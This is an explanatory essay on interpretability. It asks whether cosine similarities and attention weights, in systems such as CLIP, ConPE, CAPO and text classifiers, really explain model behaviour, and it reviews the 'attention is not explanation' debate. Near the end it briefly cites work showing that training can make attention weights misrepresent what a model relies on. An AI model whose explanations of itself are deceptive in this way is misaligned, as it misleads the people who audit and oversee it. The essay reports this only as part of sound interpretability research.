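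Ranking depends on the differences between cosines, so a high average is also less of a handicap than it seems. CLIP's loss divides each cosine by a number that had fallen to 0.01 by the end of training, then takes the exponential. A cosine 0.05 higher than another therefore has an exponential about 148 times as large, and CLIP can distinguish captions well even when their cosines look nearly equal to a person.

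### Centring and whitening

Two corrections can restore contrast without retraining the encoder. Centring subtracts the average embedding $\mu$ of a large collection from each embedding. If that average is (5, 0), the embeddings (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92 before centring and −1 after it. Whitening also rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z - \mu)$$

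where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, apply this formula to CLIP because a few high-variance directions otherwise distort its angles.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested simpler versions on language models by comparing the cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. Subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the cosines closer to the ratings in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries still varied far more than the others.

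*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) shows when a correction is worthwhile. The study compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 text encoders. For the ten encoders with well-spread embeddings, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by only 0.001 on average. For the nine with crowded embeddings, the improvement was 0.055, and removing the dominating directions nearly eliminated the alternative's advantage over cosine. One of these nine, E5-Mistral, was trained with a cosine-based contrastive loss, so such training doesn't guarantee well-spread embeddings.

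Whitening is a rescaling of the kind Steck and colleagues describe. It replaces the scale that training happened to produce with equal weight for every direction, which may or may not suit the question. Herzog and Wang's street scenes show the risk of adjusting directions without knowing what they encode.

### Comparisons that training never made

Bouhsine's defence applies to the cosines in the training loss, and Herzog and Wang's result extends it to pairs of ordinary images. Neither applies to one image encoded under two different prompts, because CLIP's training never matched prompted embeddings with captions, so no image–caption cosines determine their positions. Choi and colleagues train a prompt with a loss that contains cosines, but each one compares two images under the same prompt.

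Rotating all the embeddings under one prompt by the same angle would still leave the cosines among them and the loss unchanged, but their cosines with the unprompted embeddings could become anything. For example, if the two sets had been identical, rotating one set by 90 degrees in two dimensions would lower the cosine between each image's two embeddings from 1 to 0.

A real prompt probably can't rotate an embedding arbitrarily, because the encoder is frozen and training adjusts only a few added vectors. The cosine between an image's prompted and unprompted embeddings is therefore unlikely to be random. It measures how far the prompt rotates the embedding, but nothing in the training ensures that a small rotation means the image fits the prompt's domain factor.

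### Reading a cosine

Interpreting a cosine as shared meaning requires knowing which comparisons the training loss contained, what cosine unrelated pairs have, and how widely the values spread. A cosine of 0.60 is far above the average cosine for DINOv3, slightly above it for CLIP ViT-B/32, and well below it for the last layer of GPT-2. Whether a small difference matters depends on the spread. An excess of 0.08 is four standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.02, but less than one if it is 0.1.

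The average also depends on the images. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, expect a narrower cone for medical images because they resemble one another more than everyday photographs do. The same probably applies to an agent's camera images from a few simulated homes, so the baseline should come from the agent's own images. For one image under two prompts, the natural baseline is the cosine for other images under the same two prompts. If that is about 0.9 for nearly all of them, a value of 0.9 doesn't distinguish this image from the others.

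## Whether ConPE's attention weights explain what the agent does

In unseen domains, ConPE's guided attention beat equal weights by 14.2 percentage points. That is a good reason to include the attention layer, but it doesn't show that the weights explain the agent's actions. Choi and colleagues also present the weights as interpretable, and support this with visualizations of the weights and embeddings.

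### The published grids

The main figure on interpretability shows the attention weights in four domains. The pattern stays steady between time steps, even as the agent moves and its view changes. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues add ten tests that each change a single domain factor, and in each one the column of the prompt trained for that factor is bright. They also plot the prompted embeddings, which form clusters.

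The ten single-factor changes are the strongest evidence here. If each change brightened a column at random, only about one in ten would brighten the column that matches the changed factor. Steady columns are weaker evidence, because a layer that always gave the same prompts the most weight, whatever the image, would also produce them. The clusters are not evidence about the weights, because the frozen encoder and prompts would produce the same clusters whatever weights the layer assigned.

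Choi and colleagues don't report how often the matching column is the brightest across episodes or retrained agents. They also don't remove a prompt from a trained agent to test whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. They justify the guidance score partly by saying that attention without it tends to reach uninterpretable optima, but they show no grids from an unguided agent, so a reader can't tell whether guidance made the weights easier to interpret.

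Comparing columns within one grid can also mislead. ConPE has a separate small network for each prompt's key, which can learn to give that prompt a high score whatever the image shows. Suppose prompt A has a weight of 0.30 in every domain, while prompt B has 0.05 in normal light and 0.20 in dim light. A still has the higher weight in dim light, but only B's weight changes with the light. It is therefore better to compare each column with its own average over many domains than with its neighbours.

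The attention layer receives only a single image, and some domain factors aren't directly visible in one. Two agents with different stride lengths that stand in the same spot and face the same way get the same image, so their attention weights must be identical. The layer can respond to stride length only through clues such as positions that short strides rarely reach. The same problem applies to gravity and wind speed, which Choi and colleagues also list as domain factors in the robot arm tasks. A bright column for one of these factors would reflect where the agent or its arm has ended up, and only indirectly the factor itself.

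### The case for trusting the weights

ConPE's weights are still easier to defend as explanations than most attention weights. There are only ten of them, and each belongs to a prompt that Choi and colleagues trained for a named factor, whereas nobody decides in advance what the vector at each word in a text classifier should represent. ConPE's policy also acts directly on the weighted sum, with no further attention layers in between. If the prompted embeddings all have the same length, a larger weight always means a larger term in that sum.

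The comparison with equal weights also supports the case that ConPE's attention weights help explain what the agent does. Critics of attention in text classifiers point to models that do just as well with uniform weights, but ConPE does worse with them in unseen domains, so it evidently benefits from adjusting the weights to the image.

However, this evidence is about success over many episodes. An attention layer could also produce it by improving the state in ways unrelated to the names of the prompts. A bright column can be read as "the camera has moved" only if the weight is reliably linked to that factor, and the guidance score is supposed to provide this link.

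### What guidance does to a weight

Choi and colleagues do not examine how strong this link is, but their published equations allow some conclusions that the paper does not draw.

A prompt that leaves an image's embedding unchanged has a guidance score of 1, the highest possible, though it would have learned nothing about its domain factor. A prompt that removes the effect of its factor can score lower precisely where the agent needs it. Suppose the plain embedding of a kitchen is (1, 0) in normal light and (0.8, 0.6) in dim light, and the brightness prompt turns both into (1, 0). The prompt has completely removed the effect of brightness, but its guidance score is 1 in normal light and 0.8 in dim light, so guidance favours it more when the light is normal. If the prompt turned both embeddings into (0.8, 0.6) instead, the scores would be reversed. The contrastive loss is equally low in both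 cases because the two prompted embeddings match each other.

The learned score can also override guidance or reverse it. The following examples have two prompts and a temperature of 1:

| Learned scores | Guidance scores | Attention scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.8 and 1.6 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.8 and 2.4 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| −2 and −2 | 0.9 and 0.8 | −1.8 and −1.6 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

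The prompt with the higher cosine similarity gets the larger weight only in the top row. In the middle row, a moderate difference in learned scores outweighs the cosine guidance, and in the bottom row the negative scores reverse its effect.

Guidance alone is also unlikely to produce a grid with one bright column. For one of ten prompts to have a weight of 0.5 while the others share the rest equally, its attention score divided by the temperature must exceed theirs by ln 9, or about 2.2. If its guidance score is 0.1 higher than theirs and all the learned scores are equal, each learned score divided by the temperature must be about 22. A low temperature could make it that large, but otherwise most of the contrast comes from the learned keys.

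### How far the weights can move the agent's state

The policy receives only the state $Z$, which always includes the plain embedding $z_0$ at full strength. This limits how much changing the attention weights can affect the agent's decisions.

Let $\omega$ and $\omega'$ be two sets of attention weights for the same image. Their total variation distance is

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\omega_i - \omega'_i|$$

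This is the share of the total weight that has to move from some prompts to others to turn one set into the other. It is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that favour entirely different prompts. The plain embedding cancels when one state is subtracted from the other:

$$Z - Z' = \sum_i (\omega_i - \omega'_i)\, z_i = T\,(a - b)$$

Here $a$ is the average embedding of the prompts with more weight in $\omega$, with each prompt counted in proportion to the difference, and $b$ is the same average for the prompts with more weight in $\omega'$. Two such averages can't be further apart than the two most distant prompted embeddings, so

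$$\|Z - Z'\| \le T \cdot \max_{i,j} \|z_i - z_j\|$$

Suppose all the embeddings, including the plain one, have length 1, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The distance between any two is then $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9}$, or about 0.45. Moving all the weight from one prompt to another shifts the state, which has a length of about 1.9, by that distance and turns it by 13 degrees. Going from uniform weights on ten prompts to all the weight on one of them shifts the state by only 0.30.

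A small shift can still change an action. If turning left scores only slightly higher than going straight, almost any shift that favors going straight will reverse their order. How often this happens depends on how sensitive the policy is. *Learning Adaptive Cross-Embodiment Visuomotor Policy with Contrastive Prompt Orchestration* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPO, a later system that adopts ConPE's guidance. One of the paper's theorems assumes that the policy's output changes by at most a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of the change in its input. Under that assumption, if the output is a list of action scores, moving all the weight between two prompts in the example can change one action's lead over another by at most $0.63\lambda$. An action with a larger lead would win under any attention weights. This guarantee is useless if $\lambda$ is large, and only measurements on the trained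 policy can show how much the weights matter.

### Detecting conditions and explaining actions

Suppose an agent walks down a hall, turns left at a doorway and walks on. Its camera and the lighting stay as they were, and so do its attention weights. By Lipton's rule, an explanation of the turn has to cite something that differs between the agent's turning and its going straight. Constant weights don't differ. If $\omega$ is fixed, the change in the state from one time step to the next is

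$$Z_{t+1} - Z_t = (z_{0,t+1} - z_{0,t}) + \sum_i \omega_i\,(z_{i,t+1} - z_{i,t})$$

Every term is a change in an embedding. The agent turned at the doorway, and not a step earlier, because of something in the image, or in the policy's memory if it has one. The weights affect every embedding, but they don't explain why the agent turned when it did.

The steadiness of the weights within a domain suggests that they detect visual conditions, since those conditions stay fixed during an episode. But because the weights stay steady while the agent's actions change, they can't explain the individual actions in that episode.

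ConPE's attention weights might explain why the agent acts differently in different domains, such as when it turns left at a certain spot in dim light but goes straight there in normal light. The weights may well differ between those two cases, so they could be the cause. But the plain and prompted embeddings differ too, and a grid can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the embeddings.

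A reliable detector would still be useful. An engineer whose robot starts failing could learn from a bright camera-position column that someone has knocked the camera. The engineer would need to know how often the column is bright when the camera hasn't moved, and whether a simple classifier trained on the plain embedding would detect the problem just as well.

### Guidance in CAPO

CAPO uses ConPE's attention formula with three differences that affect how to read its weights. CAPO's formula has no temperature. One network computes the keys for all the prompts, which makes it harder for a prompt to get a high score regardless of the image. CAPO also has an extra text prompt, which Zhang and colleagues trained to bring images close to CLIP's text embeddings of the target objects. The embedding from this prompt goes straight into the state without an attention weight.

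Zhang and colleagues tested CAPO on finding objects in a single AI2THOR floor plan and ran ConPE as a baseline. They also retrained CAPO without each of its training objectives. The "visual" objective trains the lighting prompts, and the "action" objective trains the prompts for factors such as field of view and step size. The success rates were:

| Agent | Source domains | Seen domains | Unseen domains |
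|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP without prompts | 86.5% | 77.7% | 59.8% |
| ConPE | 96.1% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| CAPO | 97.9% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| CAPO without the visual objective | 92.1% | 84.5% | 81.2% |
| CAPO without the action objective | 89.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| CAPO without the text objective | 87.4% | 80.5% | 72.3% |

ConPE's results are within a percentage point of those Choi and colleagues reported for object navigation, so another group has reproduced its performance. More important for interpretation, the bottom row shows that dropping the text objective hurt performance most. But the text prompt's embedding bypasses the attention layer, so CAPO's attention grid has no column for the most important prompt.

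Zhang and colleagues also found that CAPO outperformed versions that average the prompted embeddings equally, use only the learned score or use only the cosine similarity. This is more direct evidence that the cosine similarity helps the agent perform than Choi and colleagues provide. But Zhang and colleagues published no attention grids for the version that uses only the learned score, which could have helped test whether unguided attention is harder to interpret.

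In the grids for the full version, the weights shift during an episode. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that CAPO activates the prompts that match the current conditions. Choi and colleagues took steady weights as similar support for their interpretation of ConPE. Both groups could be right if the conditions changed during the CAPO episodes but not during the ConPE ones. If the conditions stayed fixed in both, CAPO's weights are responding to something else in the images, such as the objects in view. Neither group stated in advance what pattern would count against its interpretation.

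### Two other systems that weight whole representations

ConPE and CAPO are not the only systems whose designers present such weights as a source of insight. Asai, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *ATTEMPT*, applied attention to prompts for a language model. They trained one prompt for each of six large language tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether a review is positive. For a new task, an attention layer mixes these source prompts with a newly trained target prompt, using different weights for each input. As in ConPE, one ingredient bypasses the weighting:

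$$P = P_{\text{target}} + \sum_j a_j P_j$$

The target prompt also appears in the sum, so its total coefficient is 1 plus its attention weight. ATTEMPT passes the input through a small learned network before comparing it with the prompts, whereas ConPE compares them directly. Asai and colleagues cite evidence that learned prompts may not correspond to anything meaningful in the space of word embeddings, which would make direct comparisons unreliable.

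The weights often looked sensible. For judging Yelp reviews, the layer gave a high weight to the prompt trained on film reviews. For spotting paraphrases on Wikipedia, it favoured the prompt trained on duplicate questions from Quora. But for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it gave little weight to the prompt trained on MNLI, a much larger dataset for the same kind of task.

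Asai and colleagues suggest that the MNLI prompt received little attention weight because they had already used it as the starting point for RTE's target prompt, so the attention layer may have had little to gain from adding it again. If so, the model relied on what it had learned from MNLI even though the attention weights didn't show it. The same could happen in ConPE, where the plain embedding may already contain information that a prompt would otherwise supply.

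Asai and colleagues did not remove individual prompts from a trained model, but they did test simpler designs. The scores on three tasks were:

| Design | BoolQ | NewsQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ATTEMPT | 77.1 | 61.8 | 57.6 |
| Equal weights on the source prompts | 73.6 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| No target prompt | 50.9 | 55.3 | 47.9 |

On BoolQ and WinoGrande, removing the target prompt hurt performance far more than making the weights equal. The target prompt, which has a guaranteed coefficient, therefore mattered more on these tasks than the part of the mixture the attention layer controls. Asai and colleagues also added the source prompts one at a time and found that the two from question-answering datasets helped on BoolQ but not on RTE. They did not compare these changes with the attention weights, which would have been close to a removal test.

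A variant of ConPE in the appendix computes separate attention weights for each of the 100 vectors in a prompt and performs about as well as the standard version. Its weights differ greatly between positions, with the target prompt getting much more weight at later ones. Two designs with similar accuracy would thus lead a viewer to different conclusions about which tasks the model drew on, which is another reason for caution in treating the weights as explanations.

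In *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) built agents for Atari games on four frozen networks. One summarises the state of the game, two locate key points on objects, and one separates moving objects from the background. Their method, Weight Sharing Attention, uses a single small network to compute each representation's weight from that representation and a summary of the screen. The policy receives only the weighted sum, so no representation bypasses the weights, unlike in ConPE, where the plain embedding does.

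Piccoli and colleagues present the weights as a way to see which network is most influential. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, the agent combined several networks at the start of an episode. Once the ball could get above the wall, the weight gradually shifted to the network that picks out moving objects. They suggest that tracking the ball is especially important at that stage. This is plausible, but the other networks may have become less useful on a nearly empty screen. They had found earlier that networks trained only on screens from random play did badly in Breakout. Adding expert-play screens with few bricks left to the training data raised the agent's score from 100 to 345.

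Piccoli and colleagues came closer than the others to a removal test. They trained an agent with all four networks, then removed one after another while training continued. The first two removals did no lasting harm, but performance collapsed when they removed the third network, which had the highest weight. We would expect this if the weights reflected importance, but the third removal also left the agent with only one network. The collapse may have come from losing the top-weighted network or from having to rely on the particular one that remained. Removing the top-weighted network first, with the other three still available, would have separated these possibilities.

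Replacing the learned weights with a plain average of the four representations lowered the score in Pong only from 21, the maximum, to 20.4, so the learned weights can hardly be essential there. In Ms. Pac-Man, it lowered the score from 2,530 to 643. A large weight also may not mean a large contribution, because a learned layer resizes each network's output before the weighting and can make some vectors longer than others.

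### An experiment that would decide the matter

For ConPE, three interventions would show whether the weights mean what the grids suggest. Two of them need no retraining.

One test is to remove each prompt in turn in each of the ten domains where a single factor has changed. Replacing the prompted embedding $z_i$ with the plain embedding $z_0$ would remove the prompt's effect without rescaling the other weights. This would give a ten-by-ten table of success rates to compare with the attention weights. If the weights are informative, replacing the brightness prompt should lower the success rate most in the domain where brightness has changed.

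Some agreement between a prompt's weight and the harm done by replacing it would arise automatically, because the replacement moves the state by $\omega_i \|z_0 - z_i\|$, which grows with the weight. A control could move the state by the same distance in a random direction. If that did as much harm as replacing the prompt, the agent would be sensitive to the size of the disturbance and not to what the prompt contributes.

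Swapping attention weights between domains would test whether they help explain why the agent behaves differently in dim and normal light. The experimenter would record the agent's images in dim light, compute their embeddings and combine them using the weights from normal light. Everything else the policy receives would stay the same, so any change of action would be due to the weights. Swapping weights between two episodes in the same domain would provide a baseline. If swaps between domains changed many more actions than this baseline, the weights would be part of the reason the agent behaves differently in dim light. If they changed hardly any, the weights could still be used to detect dim light but would not explain what the agent does in it.

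Testing the claim about uninterpretable optima requires retraining ConPE without $g_i$, using several random seeds. The measure of interpretability has to be fixed beforehand. One candidate is the share of single-factor changes in which the matching prompt's weight rises further above its own average than any other prompt's does, which would be about 10% by chance. Another set of agents could be trained with the guidance scores shuffled among the prompts. If the agents with unshuffled scores did clearly better on this measure than both other groups, cosine similarity would explain why their weights are more interpretable. If the agents without $g_i$ did equally well, the only remaining argument for the guidance score would be that it helps the agent succeed.

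## The dispute over attention in text classifiers

In 2019, two pairs of researchers studied text classifiers using several of the tests that ConPE still lacks. Jain and Wallace presented *Attention is not Explanation* in June, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in November with *Attention is not not Explanation*. By then the two sides had exchanged blog posts, and Jain and Wallace had revised their paper in response.

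Jain and Wallace mainly studied networks with a recurrent encoder, which reads a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and produces a vector called a hidden state for each word. One attention layer combines the hidden states, and a linear readout turns the result into an answer. For comparison, they trained networks with an averaging encoder, which computes each word's vector from that word alone.

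The tasks were classification, question answering and inference. In classification, a network had to judge, for example, whether a film review was positive or whether a hospital discharge summary described a patient with diabetes. In question answering, it had to find an answer in a news story or a few simple sentences. In inference, it had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

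One film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gave this review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention weights highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace then found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the probability at 0.01. A viewer who saw only the second set might conclude that the network judged the review negative because of the word "was". Shuffling the weights at random also changed the output little, by a median of 0.006.

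### Agreement with other measures of importance

For their correlation tests, Jain and Wallace ranked the words in a text by attention weight and by two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

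The average correlations for five groups of texts were:

| Texts | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Deletion, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Discharge summaries, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN news stories | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
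| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

These rows include the lowest and highest average correlations with gradients across all the datasets, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. However, the 0.84 comes from question answering, where the averaging encoder performed badly, much worse than the recurrent encoder.

A long text contains many words that hardly matter, and their order in any ranking is mostly noise. This could make τ low even if attention picks out the important words. Jain and Wallace answered this objection by comparing gradients with deletion. The same noise should have lowered that correlation too, but it was higher than the correlation between attention and deletion by more than 0.2 on average, except on the inference task. They acknowledged that attention might still agree with the other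 measures on the few most important words. Wiegreffe and Pinter called this part of the paper "convincing" and instead criticized the experiments that replace the weights.

### How the encoder mixes words

Jain and Wallace suspected that the gap between the two encoders arose because each hidden state in a recurrent encoder can contain information from every word. The formula for the gradient supports this. They kept the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the effect of a small change in word $x_t$ on the readout is

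$$\frac{\partial(\theta \cdot c)}{\partial x_t} = \sum_i \alpha_i \,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at word $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight, $c$ is the weighted sum and $\theta$ is the readout vector. In an averaging encoder, only $h_t$ depends on $x_t$. The sum then has a single term, and the word's own weight multiplies its whole effect. In a recurrent encoder, the word also affects the output through the other hidden states, each with its own weight. The word "waste" can therefore matter a great deal even if the weight at its position is close to zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, agree that mixing makes highlighted words misleading.

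Mixing can also explain why moving the weight from one word to another may leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a network reads only "what a waste". In the table below, each word's readout value is the score the network would give if all the weight were on that word's hidden state. A negative score means a negative review.

| Word | Original weight | New weight | Readout value without mixing | Readout value with mixing |
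|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0 | −4.5 |
| a | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | −4.6 |
| waste | 0.92 | 0.04 | −5.0 | −4.7 |

Without mixing, the new weights change the total score from −4.6 to −0.2, which raises the probability of a positive review from 0.01 to 0.45. With mixing, the probability stays at about 0.01, because any of the three hidden states would give nearly the same answer by itself.

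In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found this pattern in trained networks by passing each hidden state through the readout separately. In a sentence from SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, the hidden states of most words gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. ConPE's weights have limited influence on its state for a similar reason.

### Shuffled weights and uniform weights

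Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word originally had a large weight. Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them are strong evidence of the diagnosis, and moving weight away from those words changed the output considerably.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that small changes mean little if the task doesn't need attention. To check whether it does, they trained networks whose attention weights were uniform from the start. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. The last column comes from Tutek and Šnajder, who trained networks with ordinary attention and made the weights uniform after training.

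| Dataset | Trained with attention | Trained with uniform weights | Loss when weights become uniform after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.023 |

Attention improved the score by only 0.004 on AG News and 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets from their later experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

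The last column complicates this argument. On 20 Newsgroups, a network can learn to do well without attention, but one trained with attention loses about 0.1 when its weights become uniform. The loss is 0.35 with dot-product scores instead of Bahdanau's small scoring network. The uniform baseline shows whether attention helps with a task, but someone looking at a heatmap (the text with its words shaded by weight) wants to know whether this network relies on its weights.

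The same column also shows that the outputs of Jain and Wallace's networks depended on their attention weights. The median change in output can be small even when the output changes a lot for some texts, and on most of these datasets there were enough such texts to lower the F1 score noticeably.

### Searching for different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the model's output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when one word had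 a high original weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search has too much freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output nearly constant. The search also treats each text separately and bypasses the attention layer, which computes the weights. That layer was trained together with the rest of the network, so in their view the weights can't be judged apart from the layer. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found.

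In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who wrote on opposite sides of the dispute, summarise Jain's written reply. Jain agreed that the trained attention mechanism is the right thing to study, but asked why researchers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention reveals which one the model used.

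#### How much weights vary between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting values to see how much attention weights vary in ordinary training. On SST, the weights were much the same each time. On Diabetes, they varied widely for patients without the disease, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients were less unusual than they had seemed.

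This variation doesn't necessarily help the case for attention. If retraining a network gives similar predictions with different heatmaps, no single heatmap shows how the task has to be solved. Each heatmap could still be faithful to its own network, but a hospital that retrained its classifier might see different words highlighted for the same patient. Tutek and Šnajder found that starting values can matter even more. Dot-product attention always ended up uniform with their software's default starting values, which they had to change to get useful weights.

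#### A network trained to use different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the search over single texts with a stricter test. They trained a second network to match the original's predictions across the whole dataset while using different attention weights. For each text, its loss was

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation distance between the predictions of the new network $a$ and the original network $b$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards this divergence. The new network has to compute its own weights, so training can't set them freely for each text.

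Such networks exist. On IMDb, one had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights and an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original network. Another had a divergence of 0.615 and a score of 0.905. On Diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the score, but at 0.646 the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say the search over single texts makes this look much easier than it is. In a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", that search could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the new network spread it over several words.

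Tutek and Šnajder also question the stricter test. The new network has to copy the original's mistakes, which may lead it to learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar weights. A high divergence is also ambiguous, because the new weights might highlight either irrelevant words or other relevant ones.

The second network is a different model with its own hidden states. It shows that two networks can give the same answers with different attention weights, but the original weights could still describe the original network correctly. Jain and Wallace's search keeps the hidden states fixed, so it tests the original network, but with weights that this network might never compute.

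Tutek and Šnajder also cite Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, who showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) that training can make attention weights misrepresent what a model uses.

### Using the weights to guide a simpler network

If the alternative weights are as good an explanation as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, they should be equally useful to another model. They tested this with a simple network that processes each word separately and can't mix information between words. It received a fixed set of attention weights for each text and learned everything else itself. The F1 scores were:

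| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights performed better than those the simple network learned. On SST and IMDb, the alternative weights performed much worse than uniform ones. Anemia was an exception, as the original and alternative weights performed almost equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a few highly predictive words that any successful network has to weight heavily, and to the dataset having many more positive than negative cases. The alternative weights were also closer to the originals on Anemia than on the other datasets.

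This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary. They tend to pick out words that are informative by themselves, even to a different network. But testing weights in the simple network doesn't show whether they are faithful to the model that produced them. The network trained to differ may have learned to store the meaning of "waste" in the hidden state at "was" and then put its weight there. Those weights would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was", but they would correctly show which hidden state the network that produced them had used.

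### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder tried to remove the cause of the problem. A classifier only has to get the label right, so nothing in its training requires the hidden state at a word to retain information about that word. They tried several changes that encourage it to do so:

- They appended each word's embedding to its hidden state, or added the two together.
- They penalised the squared distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding, which they called tying.
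- They hid some of the words and trained the network to predict them as well as the label.

Tying had a large effect. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, and the points lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights of a trained network:

| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Loss from shuffling | F1 with tying | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
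| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

The networks with tying classified almost as well as before, but depended much more on their attention weights. Neutral words no longer led to the same prediction as the whole text. On AG News, the average probability of the predicted class based on a single hidden state fell from 0.89 to 0.62, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

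The other changes were less reliable. Appending the embeddings hardly affected the loss from shuffling on SST or IMDb, probably because the readout could still use the mixed hidden states. Predicting hidden words made most networks more sensitive to shuffling, but it made the SST and IMDb networks with dot-product attention slightly less sensitive.

In a preliminary experiment with ordinary training, Tutek and Šnajder stacked several recurrent layers, which gives words more opportunity to mix. On IMDb, the drop in performance from shuffling fell from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. This fits the idea that mixing makes the weights less important, although the experiment was small.

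Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not foolproof and that the field needs datasets in which people have marked the relevant words. They call attention weights faithful if they fall mostly on words a human reader would consider relevant to the decision. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, such weights would be plausible but not necessarily faithful.

### Whether heavily weighted hidden states are informative

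Most of these experiments test whether attention identifies important words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether it identifies the hidden states that are most informative about the output. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

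For each text, Wen and colleagues ranked the hidden states by attention weight. They then grouped the top-ranked hidden states from all the texts, then the second-ranked ones, and so on. To estimate the mutual information between each group and the network's outputs, they first sorted the hidden states into clusters of similar vectors. If higher attention weights mark more informative hidden states, the top-ranked group should be the most informative. They measured how well the ranking by attention matched the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts errors near the top more heavily.

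The average correlation was 0.80 for additive attention, the type Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, and 0.45 for dot-product attention. A version that computes scores with a deeper network reached 0.74. Additive attention with a recurrent encoder did best, at 0.92. Jain and Wallace found correlations of 0.08 to 0.47 for nearly the same design, but the two results don't conflict, because attention can rank hidden states well and words badly if each hidden state mixes information from several words.

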